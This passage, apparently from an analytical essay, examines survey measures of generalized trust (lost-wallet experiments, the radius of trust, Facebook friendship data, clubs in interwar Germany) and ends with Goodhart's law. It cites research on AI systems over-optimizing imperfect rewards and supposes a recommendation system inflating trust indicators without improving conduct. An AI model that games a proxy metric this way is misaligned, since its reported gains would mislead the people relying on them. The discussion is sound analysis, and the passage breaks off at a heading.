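How much this counts against the question depends on how honesty and wealth affect each other. If honest dealing helps make countries rich, then comparing only equally rich countries removes part of the difference the question is supposed to detect. If wealth makes it easier to be honest, much of the question's success may come from reflecting wealth. Tannenbaum and colleagues say they are not aiming to establish causality.

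### From countries to people and policies

Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that scepticism about using surveys to measure social capital "may be unwarranted". The wallet results support that conclusion well for comparing countries, but less well for other uses of the survey question.

Nobody asked the employees who received the wallets whether most people can be trusted, so the results can't show that trusting employees were more likely to write to the owners. Experiments on individuals have found only weak and inconsistent links of that kind. The employees also all worked at front desks in large cities, whereas the surveys covered whole populations. This mismatch probably doesn't matter much, because generalized trust and generalized morality were still the two best predictors when Tannenbaum and colleagues repeated the analysis using only survey respondents who had jobs and lived in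 cities of at least 100,000 people.

The study compares countries but does not follow them over time, which is a more serious limit for anyone who wants to *raise* trust. The main analysis averages survey answers from as far back as 1981, and each country has only one set of wallet results. Denmark may be both more trusting and more honest than another country for reasons that go back generations, so a country whose trust score rises by a standard deviation in five years won't necessarily return more wallets.

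### The dispute over email in China

China came last in the 2019 results. Staff there reported only 7% of the wallets that contained no money, according to *Randomized studies in China…* (Hung, Yiu and colleagues, 2025). Critics objected that many people in China rarely use email and might keep a wallet safe without writing to anyone.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling controversies over civic honesty measurement*, repeated the experiment in China and then went back to collect the wallets. They used 500 locations in ten cities, according to *Team sets record straight on Chinese citizens' honesty* (Yan, 2023) in the state-owned newspaper *China Daily*. Staff emailed the owners of 27.4% of the wallets, but the researchers recovered 77.8% of all the wallets. Yang and colleagues describe the email rate as similar to the 2019 rate, although the lowest national average in 2019 was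 14%.

They attribute the gap between emails and recovered wallets to culture. In their view, people in individualist cultures tend to contact the owner, while people in collectivist cultures, which put more weight on the group, tend to keep the wallet safe. In the 2019 data, countries that were more collectivist had lower email rates. Within China, Yang and colleagues found that provinces that were more collectivist had higher recovery rates.

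The original team replied in a letter with a supplement, *Additional Details for “A Closer Look at Civic Honesty in Collectivist Cultures”*. They showed that the result within China came from a statistical error. The model included a measure of collectivism, which was the same for every wallet in a city, and a separate adjustment for each city. Those adjustments already captured every difference between cities, so the model could not estimate the effect of collectivism. The estimate depended on which city the software happened to use as its baseline. It was 0.46 with Beijing and −1.99 with Shanghai, although the model fitted the data equally well. When the team removed the city adjustments, the effect was small and not significant.

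The reply was less successful in defending email as the measure of honesty. Its main evidence was that 88% of the staff who had emailed gave back a complete wallet, compared with 64% of those who had not, so emailing is a sign of honesty. But combined with the email rate, these figures imply that out of every 100 wallets, staff returned about 24 complete after emailing and another 46 complete without emailing. The original method would have counted those 46 as failures.

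Some of those 46 are not clear successes either. An owner who doesn't know where the wallet is may never collect it, even if it is safe in a drawer. An employee who had planned to keep the wallet may also hand it over when a researcher comes to ask for it.

Hung and colleagues instead made it easier to contact the owner. They left 660 wallets in Beijing and Shanghai, each with a code that staff could scan to reach the owner through WeChat, China's main messaging app. None of the wallets contained money, and staff reported 59.3% of them. Hung and colleagues warn against comparing this directly with the earlier 7%, because they used a different mix of institutions and tested messages meant to encourage reporting. Still, the difference is so large that the means of contact very likely contributed to it.

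The Chinese results cast more doubt on China's place in the ranking than on the survey question. One mismeasured country cannot create a correlation across 39, and Tannenbaum and colleagues report checks suggesting that email use does not explain the differences between countries. The correlation would be more doubtful if staff in many low-trust countries also kept wallets safe without emailing the owner, because part of the link between trust and honesty would then be a link between trust and the habit of sending emails. Researchers could test this by returning to collect the wallets in more countries.

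### Expected and actual returns

Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Caring and sharing*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, that people expect more honesty from strangers in countries where strangers are more honest, but underestimate them everywhere. They compared the wallet results with a 2019 poll that asked how likely a stranger would be to return a lost item. Expected and actual returns correlated at 0.62 across countries, but actual returns were 1.8 times as high as expected. In Toronto, survey respondents expected 23% of lost wallets to come back, but more than 80% did in an experiment there. They report that the underestimate is especially large in the Nordic countries, even though people there expect the most wallets back.

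If people are this pessimistic, much mistrust is unwarranted, which is probably the best argument for trying to raise trust directly. A campaign in Toronto could have tried to lift expectations from 23% to 80% by publicising the facts. The same campaign would mislead people in a city where few wallets are returned.

The size of the gap is less certain than these figures suggest. The poll offered three answers, from "not at all likely" to "very likely", and converting them into a percentage involves some guesswork. Respondents may also have imagined a passer-by picking up a wallet from the pavement rather than an employee who had just been asked to look after one.

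Cohn and colleagues got a different result by asking directly for percentages. They offered 299 people a cash bonus for accurately predicting reporting rates in the United States. The average predictions were 73% for wallets without money, 65% for those with $13.45 and 55% for those with $94.15. The actual rates in the United States, Britain and Poland combined were 46%, 61% and 72%. Across the three kinds of wallet, the predictions average 64% and the actual rates 60%, so these people were not pessimistic overall. But almost two thirds of them expected reporting to fall as the amount of money rose, so they were too pessimistic about the wallets with the most money.

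## Who respondents mean by "most people"

When two respondents say that most people can be trusted, one may be thinking of neighbours and colleagues and the other of strangers in a distant city. Researchers call the circle of people a respondent has in mind the radius of trust. The vagueness of "most people" did little harm overall in the wallet comparison, but it badly distorts some countries' scores. A score can also change because respondents begin to think of a wider or narrower circle of people.

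### Estimating the radius

Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel estimated the radius of trust in 51 countries in *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?* (2011). They used a round of the World Values Survey that, for the first time, also asked about six specific groups. *Determinants of Trust* (Araya and González-Vicente, 2025) lists them as three in-groups (relatives, neighbours and people the respondent knows personally) and three out-groups (strangers, people of another religion and people of another nationality).

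Delhey and his colleagues checked which of these answers correlate with the answer to the standard question. If respondents count strangers among "most people", those who trust strangers should give the trusting answer much more often than those who don't. If respondents are thinking only of people they know, their trust in strangers should make little difference to their answer. The researchers then adjusted each country's score so that a high level of trust counted for less where the radius was narrow.

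The radius was wider in rich countries and narrower in countries with a Confucian tradition. According to *How far does the radius of trust extend?* (2014), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, the adjustment moved South Korea down 18 places and Thailand down 17. China and Romania also had some of the largest changes in rank, while Argentina, Poland and Slovenia gained the most. Sweden, Norway and Switzerland scored high with or without the adjustment. Welzel told The Local (*Survey*, 2011) that South Koreans, Thais and Chinese had especially narrow circles of trust: "Their trust is extended toward familiar people, but not to strangers."

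The raw answers show the same pattern. In the World Values Survey of 2005 to 2008, 74% of the Asian respondents who said most people can be trusted also said they had little or no trust in people they met for the first time, compared with 33% in Western countries.

### China's high score

On the standard question, China is one of the most trusting countries in the world. In Ipsos' *30% of adults say most people can be trusted*, an online survey of 22,534 adults in 30 countries, 56% of Chinese respondents said most people can be trusted, tying China with India for first place. But in a Chinese survey reported in *The Invisible threshold of childbearing*, 93.84% of respondents trusted acquaintances and only 10.72% trusted strangers. The two surveys had different samples, but most of the 56% were probably not thinking mainly of strangers. In *Socio-Economic Modernization and the "Crisis of Trust"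 in China*, Steinhardt and Delhey (2020) warn that in China the question largely measures trust in people the respondent knows.

Within China, the choice of question can reverse the conclusion about where trust is highest. Some earlier studies used versions of the standard question and found the most trust in rural areas and less developed cities. Steinhardt and Delhey instead measured trust in in-groups and out-groups separately, among more than 1,900 people in 61 counties and urban districts. Trust in out-groups was substantially higher in the more developed places, while trust in family and other familiar people was about the same everywhere. A government that rewarded its most trusting counties could therefore choose quite different ones depending on the question.

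The same problem affects comparisons with other countries. *Methodology of the Comparative Sociology of Trust* found that Russia had a low level of generalized trust but a wider radius of trust and more trust in out-groups than China. China's narrow radius may also help explain why it combined a high survey score with few reported wallets, although the reliance on email probably accounts for some of that gap.

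### Asking respondents whom they had in mind

Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Assessing the validity of generalized trust questions*, asked respondents directly who they were thinking of, rather than inferring it from correlations between survey answers. Half of their British sample answered a question about "most people" and the other half a question about "people in your local area". Immediately afterwards, everyone described in their own words who had come to mind. Of those asked about "most people", 42% described people they knew and 22% people they did not know. The rest mentioned other things, such as particular professions, or named no one. Respondents who had thought of people they knew reported substantially more trust.

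*The radius of Generalized Trust among different educational groups*, a CORDIS summary of an EU-funded project, describes research in which most high trusters had thought of people they knew, whereas many low trusters had thought of strangers. The two groups were therefore partly answering different questions.

*How Valid Are Trust Survey Measures?* (Landesvatter and Bauer, 2024) tested whether a more precise question would help. In July 2021, the researchers gave 1,500 Americans three versions of the question in random order, and after each one asked who had come to mind. Three people classified 1,000 of the written answers, and a language model trained on their labels classified the rest.

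| Whom the question names | Respondents who thought of people they knew | Average trust (0 to 1) | How much more trust those respondents reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Most people" | 31% | 0.42 | 0.064 |
| People you meet for the first time | 30% | 0.40 | 0.037 |
| A total stranger you meet for the first time | 13% | 0.33 | 0.023 (uncertain) |

Asking about people met for the first time hardly changed whom respondents thought of, perhaps because every friend was once a new acquaintance. One respondent given this wording thought of friends from high school. The word "stranger" made much more difference. Landesvatter and Bauer had worried that it would also make respondents think of frightening people, but respondents did not describe more negative associations than they did for "most people".

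The true shares are probably somewhat higher than those in the table. When Landesvatter and Bauer checked the language model, it caught 71% of the answers that mentioned known people, and 86% of the answers it flagged did mention them, so it counted about a sixth too few. The American 31% is not directly comparable with the British 42%, because the American study put vague answers such as "just people as a whole" in the same category as strangers.

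The effect on the American average was nonetheless small. If 31% of respondents score 0.064 higher because they are thinking of people they know, they raise the average by 0.31 × 0.064, or about 0.02. Leaving them out would lower the score for "most people" from 0.42 to 0.40, still well above the 0.33 for strangers, so most of that gap must have another cause. Respondents who picture nobody in particular may still rate "people" higher than a "total stranger". The answer scales also differed, with seven options for "most people" and four for strangers.

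Thinking of friends may not cause people to give more trusting answers. Nobody told respondents whom to think of, so trusting people may be more likely to think of their friends. Some respondents may also have made up an explanation after answering. An experiment that randomly assigned people to think of friends or strangers would test this.

### Wording, answer scales and flattering answers

Achbari, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, calls the standard question "double barreled" because it asks about trust in one answer and caution in the other. In *Generalized Trust and Financial Risk-Taking in China*, answers about caution were not strongly correlated with answers about trust and fairness.

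Indonesia may be an extreme case. According to the magazine The Argument, just 4.6% of Indonesians told the World Values Survey in 2022 that most people can be trusted, when the alternative was that one needs to be very careful. At least half said most people can be trusted when Pew Research Center asked. Pew's alternative appears to have been that most people *can't* be trusted, which is a much harsher judgement of other people. The Argument also reports that 92% of Indonesians told Pew that their fellow citizens have good morals, so it is unlikely that nearly all Indonesians think the people around them are dishonest. The surveys may also differ in timing and method, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

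Sampling can matter as much. India shared first place in the Ipsos survey, yet a majority of Indians told Pew that most people can't be trusted. Ipsos interviewed people online and found more trust among those with degrees. Graduates are probably overrepresented among Indians who answer online surveys.

Lundmark, Gilljam and Dahlberg (2016), in *Measuring Generalized Trust*, tested the wording of the trust question and the number of answer options in two experiments, one with 12,009 volunteers and one with a random sample of 2,947 people. They concluded that the best question asks only whether it is possible to trust people, without mentioning caution as the alternative, and uses a seven- or eleven-point scale instead of two choices.

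The number of options also affects how a score changes. On a two-choice question, someone whose trust rises from 1 to 4 out of 10 may still choose the cautious answer, while someone who goes from 4.9 to 5.1 may switch to the trusting one. A campaign that swayed a few undecided people could therefore raise the percentage more than one that made many deeply suspicious people less so.

Some respondents may also give the answer that makes them look good or seems expected, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. *Generalized Trust and Financial Risk-Taking in China* mentions a proposal that China's authoritarian political system inflates its trust scores. The CORDIS summary calls for measures that are less open to the bias. Both treat the bias as a concern, but neither estimates its size.

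### How a score can rise on its own

Suppose that a share *k* of respondents think of people they know, and the rest think of strangers. Let *a* be the percentage of the first group who give the trusting answer, and *s* the percentage of the second group. The score is then

*ka* + (1 − *k*)*s*.

Suppose *a* is 80%, *s* is 30% and three in ten respondents think of people they know. The score is then 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 30 = 45%. If a popular app starts showing people more news of their friends and neighbours, so that half of respondents have someone familiar in mind when the interviewer calls, the score rises to 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55%. The app's makers can report a gain of ten points even though nobody thinks better of strangers than before and strangers treat one another no better.

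The score can also fall when trust in strangers grows. Suppose that over the following years people deal with strangers more often and trust them more, so *s* rises from 30% to 40%, but only three in ten respondents now think of people they know. The score drops from 55% to 52%. Something like this could explain why the standard question did not produce higher scores in China's more developed regions, even though people there trusted out-groups more.

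The size of the distortion depends on the gap between *a* and *s*. In the American study, those who thought of people they knew scored only 0.064 higher on the 0 to 1 scale, so moving another fifth of respondents into that group would raise the average by little more than 0.01. In China, trust in acquaintances was 83 percentage points higher than trust in strangers. If respondents there answered according to whichever group they had in mind, the same shift would raise the score by about 17 points.

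### Stable rankings and better questions

Defenders of the standard question can point out that national scores usually change slowly. *Chasing a phantom* (Steinhardt, Gong and Delhey, 2024) examined 11 Chinese survey samples from 1990 to 2020 and found that trust in "most people", in strangers and in neighbours had each held steady or risen modestly, despite public alarm about a "trust crisis". The radius of trust also seems to depend on things that change slowly. *Individualist–Collectivist Culture and Trust Radius* (van Hoorn, 2015), which uses data on up to 44,845 people in 36 countries, reports that the radius is wider in individualist cultures. *But who are those "most people" that can be trusted?* (Reeskens, 2013) links it to economic modernization across 29 European societies.

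If a country's radius stays the same, it distorts comparisons with other countries but not the country's own trend. The question is therefore more reliable for tracking one country over a few years than for ranking China against Russia. Trends are less reliable over several decades of rapid growth, since Steinhardt and Delhey cite evidence that the radius is wider among younger and urban Chinese. They also can't be relied on when someone is trying to raise the score, because the radius may then change for reasons unrelated to culture or economic growth. Stable rankings don't rule out error either, because an error that stays constant doesn't change the rankings from one survey to the next.

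Better questions can fix part of the problem. In *Measuring Generalized Trust: Two New Approaches*, Robbins (2022) developed two questionnaires that specify both whom respondents would be trusting and with what, as Hardin's formula requires. The Stranger Face Trust questionnaire covers real strangers, and the Imaginary Stranger Trust questionnaire covers imagined ones. In the second, respondents say how far they would trust a total stranger to keep a damaging secret, repay a $1,000 loan, give advice on managing money, or look after a child or other loved one. In a test with 2,041 people, Robbins found both questionnaires valid and reliable, while the common measures appeared less so.

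Landesvatter and Bauer included the four imaginary situations in their survey. Slightly more respondents thought of people they knew when answering these than when the question simply named a stranger, though the difference could be due to chance. Landesvatter and Bauer suggest that people may draw on past experience to make sense of a specific situation. The situations are also unusual, since few parents ever have to decide whether to leave a child with a total stranger. Someone who would refuse may still expect most strangers to return a wallet, so a low score on that item is weak evidence of how honest they expect strangers to be in everyday life.

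## Counting friendships and club memberships

Researchers who count friendships and club memberships don't have to ask whether "most people" can be trusted, but they must assume that people with more social ties, or the right kind of ties, are more trustworthy. The evidence for that assumption is thin. Friendships between richer and poorer people predict how well poor children do later in life, but measures of friendship agree only partly with survey trust. In interwar Germany, people joined the Nazi Party faster in towns with more clubs.

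### Putnam's argument

The American political scientist Robert Putnam did much to make social ties a popular measure of a healthy society. *The Idea of Social Capital* (Rasmusen, 2002) recounts how Putnam's 1993 book on Italy showed that regions with more civic associations tended to have better governments. In *Bowling Alone*, first an essay and then a book, Putnam argued that Americans were withdrawing from such associations. Between 1980 and 1993, the number of Americans who bowled rose by 10%, while league bowling fell by 40%. People who leave a league may enjoy the game just as much, but they no longer spend evenings with neighbours who might discuss local problems or help with them.

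On this theory, only some associations count, and a simple tally of memberships does not separate them from the rest. To count, an association's members must live near one another, meet in person and talk about more than its purpose. Paying a subscription to a national environmental organisation does not qualify, and neither does joining an internet discussion list about bowling. Some theorists also exclude hierarchical organisations. Rasmusen calls this controversial, because a Catholic priest's position makes it easier to rally a congregation around a local problem.

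*Social Capital 2025*, an essay collection from the British think tank Demos, quotes Putnam's definition of social capital as people's connections together with "the norms of reciprocity and trustworthiness that result from them". The definition assumes that connections produce trustworthiness, and a researcher who counts only the connections has not tested that assumption.

### Why a dense network can keep its members honest

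The usual explanation is that people who deal with each other repeatedly have a relationship to lose, and that friends in common give them more to lose. Chetty, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *Social capital I*, describe two versions of this idea. If a person's friends know one another, they can act together to punish bad behaviour. And if two friends have a third in common, that person can see how they treat each other and react.

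A simple model shows how this works. Suppose someone could gain *g* pounds by cheating a friend, who would then end a relationship worth *v* pounds to the cheat. The two have *m* friends in common. Each of those friends has a chance *q* of finding out, and would then also end a relationship worth *v*. A purely selfish person cheats only if

*g* > *v*(1 + *qm*).

Suppose a selfish person can gain £100 by cheating, each relationship is worth £20 to them, and each friend they share with the victim has a one-half chance of finding out. With no friends in common, cheating costs only the £20 relationship with the victim, so it pays. With ten, it costs an average of £120, so the same person stays honest. Cheating a passing stranger who knows nobody in the network costs nothing.

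The person's character is the same in all three cases. Mutual friends deter cheating by making its consequences worse, without making the person more trustworthy. Honest behaviour inside a close community may therefore show only that the community is good at punishing cheats.

Social ties make people trustworthy towards strangers only if habits of honesty learned among friends carry over to outsiders. That may happen, but a dense network can also work against outsiders. Rasmusen points out that criminal gangs and lobbies are social capital for their members, who use it to take wealth from other people. By contrast, most of the benefit of a neighbourhood patrol may go to a stranger who avoids a mugging. Adding up what members gain from their ties therefore doesn't show whether society gains.

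Putnam distinguished bonding ties, which strengthen an existing group, from bridging ties, which connect people from different backgrounds. Bridging ties seem more promising as a sign of trust between strangers because they widen the circle of people with a reason to treat one another well, but they give nobody a reason to be honest with people outside that circle.

### Facebook friendships and upward mobility

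Chetty and colleagues measured social ties on a much larger scale than earlier researchers, using data on 72.2 million American Facebook users aged 25 to 44 and their 21 billion friendships. An algorithm estimated each user's socioeconomic status from information such as education and average neighbourhood income. The researchers then calculated three kinds of measure for each county and postal area.

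The first, economic connectedness, measures friendships across class lines. For people with below-median status, it is the average share of their friends who have above-median status, divided by 50%. Nationally, the share was 38.8%, which gives a score of about 0.78. A score of 1 means that, on average, half of poorer people's friends are richer.

Cohesiveness measures how much people's friendships overlap, regardless of income. Civic engagement covers membership of volunteering groups and the number of local organisations. The table shows the main measures and how strongly each correlates with economic connectedness across counties.

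| Measure | What it counts | Correlation with economic connectedness |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering (cohesiveness) | Share of a person's pairs of friends who are friends with each other | 0.01 |
| Support ratio (cohesiveness) | Share of local friendships in which the two people have another local friend in common | −0.25 |
| Volunteering rate (civic engagement) | Share of users in at least one volunteering or activism group on Facebook | 0.46 |
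| Civic organisations (civic engagement) | Organisations with Facebook pages per 1,000 users | 0.27 |

A county can therefore score high on one measure and low on another. Many poor urban neighbourhoods have close-knit networks but few friendships with richer people.

Chetty and colleagues compared these measures with upward mobility, the average adult income rank of children whose parents were at the 25th percentile of income. Economic connectedness had a correlation of 0.65 with mobility across counties. None of the other measures was strongly related to it, and an established index of civic participation had a correlation of 0.06. In Minneapolis, 49% of poorer people's friends were better off, and children from low-income families reached the 43rd percentile on average. In Indianapolis, the figures were 32% and the 34th percentile.

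More cohesion is not always a sign of better prospects, because the relationship between clustering and mobility changed direction even between cities in Ohio. Neighbourhoods with more clustering had higher mobility in Cleveland and Columbus, where clustering was fairly low, but lower mobility in Akron and Youngstown, where it was higher.

These are correlations, and mobility is not a measure of trustworthiness. A richer friend can pass on news of a job or recommend someone for it without anyone becoming more honest. Clustering and the support ratio, the two measures closest to the theory of mutual enforcement, predicted mobility poorly. This doesn't refute the theory, since a close-knit community could be honest and still offer few good jobs. But it means that the link between economic connectedness and mobility is not evidence that social ties produce trustworthiness.

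### British friendships and survey trust

*Social Capital in the United Kingdom* (Harris, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) applied similar methods to 20.5 million British Facebook users. Economic connectedness again predicted upward mobility, with a correlation of 0.57 across English local authorities. The share of "long ties", friendships between people with no friends in common, correlated more strongly, at 0.70. The support ratio, which measures the reverse, had only a weak relationship with mobility in the United States.

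The British project also surveyed Facebook users about their wellbeing and trust, so researchers could compare individuals' answers with their friendships. In a March 2025 summary, Harris and colleagues compare people by the share of their friends who are in the top tenth of the status scale. Those with the largest share, about one in five, expressed 23% greater trust than those with the smallest, about one in 40, after adjusting for their own income. People in tighter-knit networks also expressed more trust.

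*Friends with benefits*, by the Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy that worked on the project, reports that among the 3,770 users surveyed, those with more long ties expressed less trust and felt more disconnected. Yet poor children earned more as adults in places where long ties were common. A policy-maker trying to raise trust scores might therefore want to encourage different kinds of friendship from one trying to raise mobility.

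The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because one compares individuals and the other compares places. People with many long ties, meaning friendships with no mutual friends, may also have moved often, which could leave them less settled and less trusting. The survey result fits the theory of mutual enforcement, since a long tie has no mutual friend to notice cheating. But it is equally consistent with lonely people having more scattered friendships.

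Harris and colleagues included the link between friendships and trust in the first version of their paper. In the December 2025 version, they avoid comparing individuals' networks with individuals' outcomes. They worry that such comparisons partly reflect how well off people's families were in childhood, which is hard to adjust for because the status estimates contain errors. Among users who reported their household income, the correlation between income and estimated status was only 0.39, though this is partly because status also covers things such as wealth.

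Crime is the closest measure in the British data of how people treat one another. Areas with more cross-class friendships had less crime, but neither these friendships nor long ties had a robust relationship with crime after the researchers controlled for other characteristics of the area. BIT suggests that friendships could still affect crime indirectly, through those characteristics. The project's main evidence linking friendships to trust is therefore the survey result, which records what people say about trust rather than whether they are trustworthy.

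The friendship data reflect real differences in community life. BIT's researchers visited pairs of neighbourhoods with similar populations but different levels of cross-class friendship, without knowing which had more. They identified the better-connected neighbourhood every time. In well-connected places, libraries and community centres ran several activities a day, while similar buildings elsewhere often stood empty.

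British friendships across class lines are also about as likely as others to involve mutual friends. Harris and colleagues found that 2.7% of them were long ties, or friendships without mutual friends, compared with 3.0% of friendships between two poorer people and 2.6% of those between two richer people. A friendship can therefore bridge a class divide and still belong to a close-knit network, so counts of bridging ties and long ties measure different things.

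### Clubs and the rise of the Nazi Party

Interwar Germany is a warning against treating social ties as a sign of a healthy society. *Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth, 2017) found that the Nazi Party grew faster in towns with more clubs and associations per person. Some theorists had argued instead that the Nazis drew their support from isolated people whose traditional communities had broken down.

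They collected directories from 229 German towns and cities, mostly from the 1920s, and counted 22,127 clubs and associations, leaving out political and religious ones. Almost half were sports clubs, choirs, gymnastics clubs or animal breeders' associations. They then used a sample of Nazi Party membership cards to estimate how many people in each town joined the party between 1925 and January 1933, when Hitler became chancellor.

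In towns with above-median numbers of clubs per person, about 35 people per 1,000 joined the party, compared with 28 per 1,000 elsewhere. After adjusting for town size and the shares of Catholics and blue-collar workers, Satyanath and colleagues found that people joined the party at least 15% faster in towns with one standard deviation more clubs. The result was similar when they counted only civic clubs, such as those for chess, hiking and music, so military clubs do not explain it.

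Clubs gave Nazi party members a way to reach people who already knew and liked them. A salesman in Marburg who belonged to two gymnastics clubs joined the party in 1929 and recruited many others through the clubs. Another man admired a quiet colleague, then learned that he was a local leader of the party. After that, the man recalled, "my opinion of it as a group of criminals changed completely". He may have judged his colleague's manners correctly, but they were not evidence of whether the party deserved his trust.

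Nazi Party entry was also higher in towns with more bridging clubs. Satyanath and colleagues classed chess clubs as bridging, because anyone who liked chess could join, and exclusive gentlemen's clubs as bonding. An increase of one standard deviation in bridging clubs was associated with an increase of 0.17 standard deviations in party entry, compared with 0.29 for bonding clubs. The difference between the two figures could be due to chance. These results count against the view, which Satyanath and colleagues attribute to Putnam, that bridging ties should always be benign.

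The effect of clubs depended on political institutions. Satyanath and colleagues measured how stable each German state's government was by how long its longest-serving government had lasted, how long its longest-serving party had held office, and how long at least one of the main democratic parties had governed. They analysed Prussia separately because it contained about half the towns.

| Towns | Change in party entry for one standard deviation more clubs (standard deviations) |
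|---|---|
| States with less stable governments, outside Prussia | 0.44 |
| States with more stable governments, outside Prussia | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Prussia | 0.14 (not significant) |

Prussia had a stable democratic government until the national government removed it in July 1932. Prussia also cracked down on paramilitaries, banned many demonstrations and stopped Hitler from speaking there for long periods, so the comparison can't separate the effect of stable government from the effect of willingness to act against extremists. Either way, the same clubs helped the Nazis much less under some governments than under others.

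The study is observational, and places with many clubs may have differed in other ways that attracted people to the Nazi Party. When Satyanath and colleagues compared towns only within the same state, the main effect fell by about half and was marginally significant. They also tried to isolate the clubs' effect by predicting how many clubs a town had in the 1920s from its gymnastics and singing clubs in the 1860s. Those early clubs were nationalist but mostly liberal, so they are unlikely to reflect early support for Nazi ideas. This method gives a causal estimate if the early clubs affected party entry only through the later ones. The estimates were two to four times as large as the ordinary ones, but the within-state estimate was not significant.

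The German evidence shows that a dense network can spread misplaced trust. Nobody measured how club members treated strangers, so it doesn't show that clubs made people less trustworthy.

### What a recommendation system could raise

An AI system that suggests friends or groups could raise all of these network indicators without making anyone more trustworthy. This is an inference from how researchers calculate the indicators, since none of these studies tested such a system. Chetty and colleagues used Facebook friendships as a proxy for friendships in everyday life, and say their analysis does not show the effects of online networks themselves.

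The volunteering rate would be the easiest to raise. It is the share of users who belong to at least one Facebook group whose title suggests volunteering or activism. If a system persuades thousands of people to tap "join", the rate goes up even if none of them volunteers.

Economic connectedness is only slightly harder to inflate. For example, a poorer user might have 100 friends, 40 of them better off. If the system suggests 20 better-off people and the user adds them all, the share of better-off friends rises from 40% to 50%, even if the user never speaks to any of them. The share also reaches 50% if the system stops showing the user's posts to poorer friends and 20 of those friendships end, because 40 of the remaining 80 friends are better off.

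A system could raise clustering by introducing a user's friends to one another. Someone with four friends has six pairs of friends. If two of those pairs know each other, clustering is 33%, and connecting two more pairs doubles it to 67%. The new connections might also turn some long ties, the friendships that best predicted mobility in Britain, into ordinary friendships.

Some of these suggestions could do good. People who meet through a group and come to rely on one another may also start to treat each other better. BIT's fieldwork suggests that this takes shared activities, since bringing people from different income groups into the same place was not enough. But if a system is rewarded for the number of connections, one made through weekly choir practice counts no more than an accepted friend request.

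More connections could also help dishonest people. If a swindler persuades a few members of a close-knit group to accept a friend request, the swindler will appear to the rest as a friend of their friends. If the system then recommends the swindler to them, the group gains connections and its members may become more trusting even though they have less reason to be.

To find out whether a recommendation system improves conduct, researchers would have to measure conduct directly. Tannenbaum and colleagues did this for the generalized-trust question by comparing survey answers with how often people returned lost wallets. In a similar experiment, researchers could introduce the recommendations in some randomly chosen towns and not in others, then plant wallets in both groups of towns. The wallets should belong to strangers, because people may return a friend's wallet only to keep the friendship.

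## What optimization does to a trust indicator

A recommendation system that adds friendships without making anyone more honest is an example of Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart proposed the law in 1975, after several central banks had tried to control inflation by steering quantities that had moved with it. Thomas and Uminsky recount in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (2020) that the relationship usually broke down once the banks made such a quantity a target. Researchers have since worked out mathematically when this happens and how bad it gets, and their results also apply to trust scores.

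### Picking the highest scores

The simplest model splits a score into two parts:

score = trustworthiness + discrepancy.

The discrepancy is everything else that affects the score, such as question wording, the people respondents have in mind or a recent advertising campaign. It can be positive or negative.

In the lost-wallet comparison, Tannenbaum and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between a country's survey trust and its wallet reporting. Suppose that wallet reporting is a perfect measure of trustworthiness, and that trustworthiness and the discrepancy both follow normal distributions, or bell curves. If someone picks a country because its trust score is 2 standard deviations above average, its expected trustworthiness is only

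0.58 × 2 = 1.16

standard deviations above average. A very high score usually comes partly from trustworthiness and partly from a favourable discrepancy, and only the first part brings wallets back. The estimate is also loose, since about one in thirteen countries with that score would be less trustworthy than average.

The same assumptions show what happens as the selection gets stricter. The averages in this table are in standard deviations above the overall average.

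| Cases picked by score | Average score | Average trustworthiness | Correlation within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Top half | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.02 | 0.28 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.55 | 0.22 |

Stricter selection still raises average trustworthiness, but it also widens the gap between score and trustworthiness. Within the top group, the score is a poor guide to which case is best.

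All of these figures concern selection among countries as they already are. They do not predict how much trustworthiness would rise if a government raised its own country's score by 2 standard deviations.

### When discrepancies can be extreme

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the harm from optimizing a measure depends largely on how the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is distributed. Very large discrepancies almost never occur under a bell curve, but they are much more common under a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of personal wealth. The paper's main results assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal.

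When the goal and the measure's error are both normally distributed, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top scores shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case "benign" because the goal keeps improving even as the correlation weakens.

When the goal has an upper limit and the discrepancy follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, the correlation between goal and score can turn negative among the top scores. For example, suppose that candidates' true quality runs from 0 to 1, and that only those who score at least 10 get through. They all need a large discrepancy, and the worst candidates need the largest. Under a power law, the more discrepancy candidates need, the further those who get through tend to exceed that amount. Under one such power law, successful candidates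 exceed the threshold by an average of half the distance between it and their true quality, so those with a quality of 0 average 15 and those with a quality of 1 average 14.5.

In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical example, raising the threshold at first improves the average quality of the selected candidates. The average then falls sharply, back to what it would have been without selection. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a similar result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for AI systems that learn from an imperfect reward. If the errors in the reward are independent of the true goal and have a sufficiently heavier tail, extreme selection on the reward leaves the goal no better than average.

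Optimization can do more harm if the discrepancy between the indicator and the goal depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the worst candidates have the most extreme discrepancies, and the average goal value of those selected falls without limit as selection tightens. Trust scores could plausibly have a milder version of this problem, since a person who plans to defraud others has more reason than an honest person to try to seem honest.

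These extremes probably matter little for national surveys. A percentage can't go above 100, there are only about two hundred countries, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the catastrophic case. They also examined two models that score language models' answers and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. But an AI developer can compare far more versions of a system than there are countries, so even rare discrepancies could affect which version scores highest.

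El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation system to show how this might happen. The simulated user's tastes drift towards whatever the system has recommended, and the developer's test underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, test results had a correlation of 0.8 with true performance, well above the 0.58 for trust and wallets. Yet the version with the best test result scored only 986 on true performance, when the highest true score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not treat this toy model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that the version with the best test result can perform poorly even when test results correlate strongly with true performance.

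### Four ways a proxy can fail

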